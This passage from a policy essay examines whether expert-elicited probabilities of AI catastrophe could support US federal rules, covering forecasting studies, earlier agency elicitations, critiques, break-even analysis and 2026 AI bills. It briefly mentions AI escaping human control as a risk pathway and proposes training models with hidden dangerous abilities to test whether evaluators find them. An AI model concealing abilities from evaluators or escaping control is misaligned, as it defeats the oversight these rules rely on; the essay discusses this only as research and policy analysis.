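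In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, first without conditions and then assuming that AI had reached a stated level of skill. The median specialist's estimate rose from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent when they also assumed safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. These figures are more useful than an overall probability of doom because they link a measurable change in AI, and specific precautions, to a defined harm.

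The method works best where some steps have a historical record, as break-ins do. It is harder to apply to an AI system that escapes human control, because there is no agreement on the steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces possible pathways for several such dangers. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose "dark speculation", in which people invent detailed catastrophe scenarios before anyone quantifies them. This partly answers Shackle's objection that experts may not have a complete list of possibilities, but a longer list can still omit the scenario that happens.

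### The studies against EPA's five elements

None of the five main studies has all five of the elements that EPA's task force required of an elicitation.

| Study | Unambiguous question | Formal protocol | Evidence summarised and shared | Interviewer encodes beliefs | Probabilities as output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Mostly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| 2023 researcher survey | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
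| 272-expert Delphi | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Expert panel, ninth wave | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| RAND Delphi | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |

The marks for shared evidence are generous. Between rounds of the Delphi study, the experts saw one another's ratings and comments, along with summaries that a language model had helped write. This exposed them to arguments but was not equivalent to a briefing book that covers every respectable side of the dispute.

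The lack of an interviewer matters most. All five groups collected answers in writing, so nobody could ask an expert who typed "5 per cent" whether they really meant one in twenty. In the public survey, a change of format moved the answer by a factor of 750,000, which shows how much such a check can matter for rare events.

The Delphi experts were also asked for far more judgments than EPA's experts. On average they claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 risks. An expert who answered every question on eight risks had to give 16 probability distributions and more than 200 ratings of who was vulnerable or responsible. EPA's interviewers spent about eight hours with each expert on essentially one number.

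The estimates from these studies are still better documented than Hubinger's, because anyone can read the questions and see the distribution of answers. The tournament and the expert panel come closest to the standard, and a team could add interviews to either design.

### How these forecasters have done on AI questions

Some of the forecasters' short-range predictions can now serve as seed questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 questions that had resolved, out of 172 in the 2022 tournament. Four of these concerned AI progress, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

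| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. But all four results share one cause, faster general progress in language models, so they provide less evidence than four independent seed questions would.

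Other comparisons mostly point the same way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both specialists and superforecasters underestimated AI test scores in forecasts made from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning researchers improved by the second year, while superforecasters did not. Todd (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026) reached a similar ranking for the 18 months to October 2026 and found AI company leaders only slightly too optimistic. In the biological study, most specialists expected AI to match a team of top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by the time the study came out.

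The expert panel's forecasts have also lagged behind AI progress. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with an 80 per cent success rate, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

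In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk were all close to zero, so weighting the panel by performance would not resolve its disagreement about catastrophe. Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and simply extrapolating current trends was more accurate than the typical member of either group. Specialists did better on AI progress, which is some reason to take their higher risk estimates more seriously. But predicting test scores is a different skill from predicting whether powerful AI will kill people, and no question in the tournament has yet tested the second. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

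In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing weekly risk forecasts by a group of AI models, which search the web and submit probabilities with reasons. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) cites the models' near-superforecaster accuracy on a standard test. That is good evidence that they forecast ordinary questions well, but superforecasters have been the weakest group at forecasting AI progress. The models can also read the published panel results, so their agreement with a panel would add little evidence.

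The panel underestimated the pace of AI, which probably made its risk figures too low, but its own answers suggest the error is limited. If rapid progress were certain, the median expert's probability of losing a tenth of humanity by 2030 would rise from 0.3 to about 1 per cent, and by 2050 from 2 to 5 per cent. These are roughly threefold increases, while the worried and sceptical groups in the 22-person collaboration differed by a factor of more than 150. Most of their disagreement must therefore be about what powerful AI would do, which better forecasts of its arrival would not settle.

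## Whether an elicited AI probability could support a federal rule

Federal agencies relied on specialists' probabilities to very different degrees in the six cases, and later evidence could test only some of the answers.

| Case | What the experts estimated | Data available | What the number did | Who reviewed it | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor accidents | How an accident unfolds once the core is damaged | Equipment records, computer models, few experiments | Fed a risk study that led to changes at one plant | Several outside committees | Experiments and newer models, with mixed results |
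| Pipe breaks | How often pipes break, by size of break | Leaks and small breaks, no large ones | Helped set the break size in a proposed rule | The NRC's advisory committee and an outside reviewer | Small breaks only |
| Volcano | Yearly chance of molten rock entering the repository | A few eruptions nearby, none through the site | Put the risk above a legal cut-off, so DOE had to analyse it | NRC staff | A second panel gave a similar answer |
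| Fine particles | Deaths avoided by cleaner air | Large studies of human populations | Showed the uncertainty around estimates from those studies | Two sets of outside reviewers | Most ranges held, most medians were high |
| Nicotine | How smokers would respond to a cap | Trials whose participants could still buy ordinary cigarettes | Supplied nearly all of the estimated benefit | Four outside reviewers | None |
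| Polar bears | Chance that regional populations vanish | Bear counts, ice records, climate models | Confirmed a trend already clear from other evidence | Two federal courts | None yet, since the forecasts run to mid-century and beyond |

AI catastrophe is most like the nicotine case, in which FDA had little to go on besides expert judgment, and least like the fine-particle case, in which EPA would still have had an estimate without its experts.

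A panel on AI would also lack an accident model that specialists accept. The reactor experts disagreed about temperatures and pressures but agreed on the order of events, in which the core melts, the vessel fails, and containment is then threatened. For AI, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that specialists contest both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the main parameters, which makes existing analyses hard to use for setting thresholds or comparing policies. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) try to provide an accident model for AI, but no agency has adopted one for a rule.

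Precursor statistics for AI disasters are also missing. The pipe-break panel had never seen a large break, but it had decades of data on leaks and cracks, and the NRC had a rough formula for estimating the frequency of breaks from that of leaks. The volcanologists could date and map a few old eruptions. AI systems already cause smaller harms, but nobody has shown how often a small AI incident grows into a disaster. *Dark Speculation* (2025) notes that even cyber insurers, who work in a related and fast-changing field, rely almost entirely on past claims.

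AI also changes quickly. Volcanism near Yucca Mountain had gone on for about 11 million years, and the pipe panel could assume that reactors would run much as before. FDA's panel had a harder task because nicotine pouches reached the market after it gave its answers. Estimates about AI could go out of date while an agency was still reading comments on its proposal. Most specialists' forecasts of laboratory skill went out of date before the 2025 study of AI and epidemics came out.

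Experts with money at stake have served on earlier panels. Employees of Westinghouse, which designs reactors, sat on the reactor and pipe-break panels, and DOE put the lead author of its own earlier estimates on its volcano panel. AI companies' staff have the same kind of conflict, but they also know the most about the newest systems, so an agency would probably do better to include some of them, disclose their ties, and publish the result with and without their answers.

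The polar bear listing, like a rule on AI extinction risk, concerned a possible extinction decades away. But the listing rested mainly on changes biologists had already observed, such as bears growing thinner as the ice shrank.

### An imagined AI rule under the Peer Review Bulletin

Suppose the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring developers of the most capable AI models to pass an outside safety test before release. The rule would cost $2 billion a year, and the department would commission a panel to estimate how much the rule would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

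The panel's estimate would almost certainly count as a highly influential scientific assessment, because OMB counts the costs and benefits of any rule based on the estimate toward the $500 million threshold. The estimate would probably qualify even if the rule fell well below that threshold, because an official probability of AI catastrophe would be novel and controversial. OMB expected the novelty and controversy tests to matter most where an agency could not easily predict the economic effect.

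Finding reviewers would be harder than classifying the estimate. The department would have to exclude its own scientists and the members of the panel. It would also have to examine each remaining candidate's investments, employer, consulting work, grants and appearances as an expert witness, including ties to companies the rule covers and to "other stakeholders", which presumably means advocacy groups too. That would raise questions about many AI researchers on both sides of the debate. Competitive research grants generally do not count against a reviewer, and the department could use someone with a conflict if it needed the expertise, though it should consider disclosing the conflict.

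Specialists in elicitation, reactor risk or insurance might be the best reviewers, even if they know little about AI. They could judge whether the questions were clear and the arithmetic sound, which is most of what EPA's reviewers did, but not whether the panel had overlooked a route to disaster. To check that, the department would need AI researchers who disagree with one another, and OMB notes that the National Academies deliberately recruit reviewers with strong opinions. The department could also commission the whole study from the Academies, since under the Bulletin the main findings of their reports are presumed to need no further review.

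Labelling the answers as individual opinions would avoid the review, but the department could then only quote them in the rule's preamble, not base its own benefit estimate on them. It would lose most of its case, because a rule against AI catastrophe would have much less other support than the polar bear listing, which could be justified without its model.

Two of the Bulletin's exemptions might apply to AI. One covers sensitive national security information if review would interfere with necessary secrecy or speed. An agency might invoke it for estimates that draw on tests of whether a model can help build weapons. If Congress required a licence for each model, the licensing exemption might cover an estimate made for a single licence, but not an estimate supporting a general rule for all models.

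### The argument that the numbers are too unreliable

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the use of AI existential risk probabilities in public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, an official who restricts AI because of a probability must therefore be able to explain where it came from. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three possible explanations and think that all of them fail for human extinction.

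One way to estimate a probability is induction from similar past events, as when an insurer sets a driver's premium from the accidents of similar drivers. For AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

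Analysts can also deduce a probability from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid, although nobody has recorded such an impact, because they have seen thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls with size. There is no comparable theory of how technology will progress or how people will govern it.

The remaining basis for an AI probability is personal judgment, backed by the forecaster's record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a record is almost no evidence of how well someone forecasts rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. They calculate that, under the logarithmic scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95 per cent chance of scoring higher.

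That figure depends on their assumption that the two are forecasting different events. If both forecast the same events, luck affects them almost equally, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough. If all the events have true probabilities below 1 per cent, roughly 1,000 are enough. The main obstacle is that nobody has 1,000 comparable catastrophes to ask about, so the argument about scoring depends on the argument about missing precedents.

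Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and forecasting enthusiasts overlap with communities that worry about AI. The logarithmic scoring rule also pushes estimates up, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They accept that other biases may push estimates down but set these aside, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

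### How the argument fares against the six cases

This argument's standard of justification would cast doubt on some evidence agencies already use. No country had capped nicotine when FDA asked its panel about it, and no theory predicts how millions of smokers would react. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that precedent is a matter of degree, as they say themselves, and that FDA at least had trials of the cigarettes in question. This distinction is fair, but it suggests a sliding scale on which AI scores badly rather than a category of risks for which officials must never use a number.

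Disagreement alone does not disqualify a number either. The essay cites a gap of at least a hundredfold between a fairly worried specialist and a fairly unworried superforecaster in the 2022 tournament. The bounds on the panel's disagreement spanned up to a factor of a thousand for the largest pipes, and the NRC still used the results, which it could do because it added a margin and still required plants to survive the largest break. An AI rule could include similar protection against a wrong estimate, for example by requiring the agency to revisit it every two years.

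The essay recommends trusting forecasting experts over AI specialists, but superforecasters have since done worse than specialists at predicting AI progress.

The best-known reply is that an official who refuses to give a probability acts on one anyway. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022), a paper for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), takes this point from the economist Milton Friedman. People who say that nobody can put odds on a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow still take the train, which they would not do if they thought an attack likely. An official who declines to regulate is likewise betting that the rule's costs would exceed its benefits.

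In EPA's 2026 turbine analysis, a benefit without a dollar value adds nothing to the total, just as if it were zero. But an official's decision not to issue a rule shows at most that the official thinks the benefit is below some level, and it may instead reflect a lack of legal authority or staff. It does not show that a panel's estimate of 5 per cent is better than its estimate of 0.1 per cent. The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule, whom Phillips-Robins quotes, object that probabilities extracted "by brute force" have no credible basis. Phillips-Robins answers that officials should then make better estimates, which is good advice where better evidence exists.

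A reader commenting under the essay gave a stronger reply, that uncertainty about the risk weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and they promised to argue for this in a later essay. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can know whether a restriction would raise or lower it. The same reader asked why policies should have to work if the risk is negligible but not if it is high.

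Others would act without a probability. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who accepts "a large margin of safety" against a potential catastrophe whose likelihood nobody can determine. But AI may also prevent disasters. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* also quotes the legal scholar McGinnis, who sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk now because it would delay extraordinary benefits. Phillips-Robins thinks precaution gives no guidance when both action and inaction could be catastrophic, since AI might cure the worst diseases or destroy humanity.

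### Break-even analysis: what the rule has to change

An agency can use break-even analysis to calculate how much a rule must reduce a risk for its benefits to equal its costs, without first estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. The Department of Homeland Security has used this approach for rules against terrorism, another threat whose probability nobody knows.

Take the imagined testing rule, at $2 billion a year, and a catastrophe that kills a million Americans. At $13 million per death, roughly the value that federal agencies use, the loss is $13 trillion. The rule breaks even if it cuts the annual probability of that loss by

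$2 billion ÷ $13,000 billion ≈ 0.00015,

or about 1.5 in 10,000.

The total probability of catastrophe matters only because it limits how much risk a rule can remove. If the annual chance without the rule is 1 in 100, the rule must remove about 1.5 per cent of the risk. At 1 in 1,000, it must remove about 15 per cent, and at 1 in 10,000, even removing all the risk would not be enough. Two experts can therefore both support the rule even if their estimates of the danger differ tenfold, and they can agree about the danger but still disagree about whether testing would help.

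The answer depends heavily on which loss the agency has in mind.

| Loss | Value | Cut in annual probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion in damage | $100 billion | 2 in 100 |
| 100,000 American deaths | $1.3 trillion | 1.5 in 1,000 |
| A million American deaths | $13 trillion | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| Human extinction | $600 trillion | 1 in 300,000 |

The value for extinction is the jurist Richard Posner's "minimum estimate", which Phillips-Robins cites. At that scale, nearly any guess that the rule reduces the danger would justify it, and a guess that it slightly increases the danger would justify rejecting it. Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to distrust calculations that depend on tiny probabilities of enormous losses and to make a plausible case in words as well. A panel must also be free to answer that the rule would make things worse.

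The 2003 Circular A-4 directs agencies to focus on costs and benefits to people in the United States and to report effects elsewhere separately. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so if a million deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, the domestic loss would be about $540 billion. The rule would then have to cut the annual probability by almost 4 in 1,000.

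The $2 billion may also be too low, since it leaves out the cost to the country if useful AI arrives later. If delay cost another $98 billion a year, the rule would need to cut the annual probability of a million American deaths by about 8 in 1,000 instead of 1.5 in 10,000. An agency would need a separate estimate of that cost, and the companies the rule would regulate are among those best placed to supply it.

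### Which AI studies ask for the reduction

Most AI studies estimate only how likely a catastrophe is. The 2022 tournament and the 2023 survey of researchers included no questions about what any rule would change. Romanosky and colleagues asked about specific kinds of policy, but their panel rated desirability and feasibility, and an agency cannot convert those ratings into a change in probability.

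Saeri and colleagues came closer by asking for the chance of catastrophic harm with and without "pragmatic" measures. Even with the measures, the panel put five of the 24 risks above 10 per cent. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the mean estimate fell from 21.5 to 12 per cent over about five years, or roughly 2 percentage points a year. If the experts were thinking of a million American deaths, that is more than a hundred times the reduction a $2 billion rule needs. If they were thinking of $100 billion in losses, the rule roughly breaks even. Because the study did not specify the kind of loss or the measures, an agency could not use the difference to justify any particular rule.

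The Forecasting Research Institute compared slow and rapid AI progress. Its panel thought rapid progress was more dangerous because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. This is relevant to rules that would slow AI development, but the two scenarios may differ in many ways besides speed, and a US rule might not replace the rapid scenario with the slow one.

The 2025 study of epidemics fits the need best, because its specialists estimated the risk with and without two named precautions. They estimated that the precautions would cut the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths by 1.1 percentage points. If all the deaths were American, that would be about seven times the reduction needed to justify a $2 billion rule. If only 4 per cent were American, the rule would need a cut of nearly 4 percentage points, more than the whole estimated risk of 1.5 per cent. The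 true break-even point is lower, because 100,000 deaths is the minimum for the event and a severe epidemic could kill many more. The specialists estimated only the combined effect of the two precautions, so a rule that required just one would need its own estimate.

Asking for the probability with and without a rule has a practical flaw. An expert who answers in whole percentages will probably give the same figure twice, and a cut of 1.5 in 10,000 will disappear in the rounding. An agency could ask for ratios, as the NRC did with pipes, or split the effect into steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 per cent of the risk comes from models that the testing rule covers, that the tests detect the danger 30 per cent of the time, and that developers then fix it half the time. The rule removes

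0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06,

or 6 per cent of the risk. It breaks even if the annual chance of a million American deaths is at least about 1 in 390 without it.

The middle step can be partly measured. Researchers could train models with hidden dangerous abilities and count how often the testers find them. The results would give the agency data on that step and seed questions for the panel, though abilities that researchers plant may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own.

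A second comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that even this cannot work, because companies already make their systems more controllable to sell them, so there is no clear baseline without precautions. This is a good objection to estimates of overall doom. But a regulatory analysis needs a narrower baseline, the world without this particular rule, which includes the companies' voluntary work. The panel would still have to predict that work, which might be difficult.

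### Proposals to put catastrophic risk into agency analysis

Phillips-Robins proposed an amendment to Circular A-4 that would tell agencies to apply cost-benefit analysis to catastrophic risks and support that analysis with a qualitative case. A companion executive order would require relevant agencies to send OIRA a yearly plan with expert estimates of the probability and size of each threat. This requirement would be close to a standing request for elicited probabilities.

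Better methods would not help if no agency starts a rule. In *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022), written for LawAI, Livermore points out that OIRA mostly reacts to agencies' proposals, so nobody has to analyse the costs and benefits of doing nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor want the burden of proof to fall on those who would restrict AI, and the review process already puts it there. Livermore proposes that OIRA lead a government-wide search for catastrophic risks that agencies could reduce at reasonable cost. The search would build on the "prompt letters" of the George W. Bush administration, in which OIRA urged agencies to act on neglected risks.

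When OMB revised the Circular in 2023, LawAI (2023) asked it to cover catastrophic and existential risks explicitly and to stop discounting irreversible effects, since discounting gives effects less weight the further off they are. OMB has since withdrawn that revision, so advocates would have to start again. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that governments do not need to give future generations special weight, because standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. The break-even figures are consistent with that view, provided the spending reduces the risk.

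Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) quotes language that OMB could borrow from the rules on environmental impact statements. Under that language, agencies would consider unlikely catastrophes if the analysis has credible scientific support and is "not based on pure conjecture". An estimate of how often testers miss a dangerous AI ability would probably meet that standard, but a bare probability of human extinction might not.

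A 2022 law requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. RAND (2024) wrote the resulting report, which covers AI among other hazards. Such a broad assessment can help set priorities, but a cost-benefit analysis needs an estimate of a particular rule's effect.

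### The 2026 bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous AI models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the regulator limit how fast a developer's AI capabilities grow. Nothing in the description suggests that any of the bills would require an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

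Other proposals rely on thresholds of harm. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) describes a draft that would let the government block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports on a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies. According to LawAI, another draft, the Great American AI Act, would give $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, and have it oversee private auditors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the act defines catastrophic risk much as recent state laws do, by deaths, serious injuries and major property damage.

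These definitions specify how severe an event must be. The closest the Anthropic draft's summary comes to a required likelihood is the word "imminently," which a court would have to interpret. Existing state and foreign laws avoid this problem because "risk assessment" in them means identifying a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

An agency might need a probability even if Congress never asked for one. Circular A-4 would require a formal analysis of uncertainty for a Commerce Department rule with effects above $1 billion a year, unless Congress or the White House exempted the rule. An expert elicitation might not be finished in time, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, and EPA's twelve-expert study of fine particles took almost two years.
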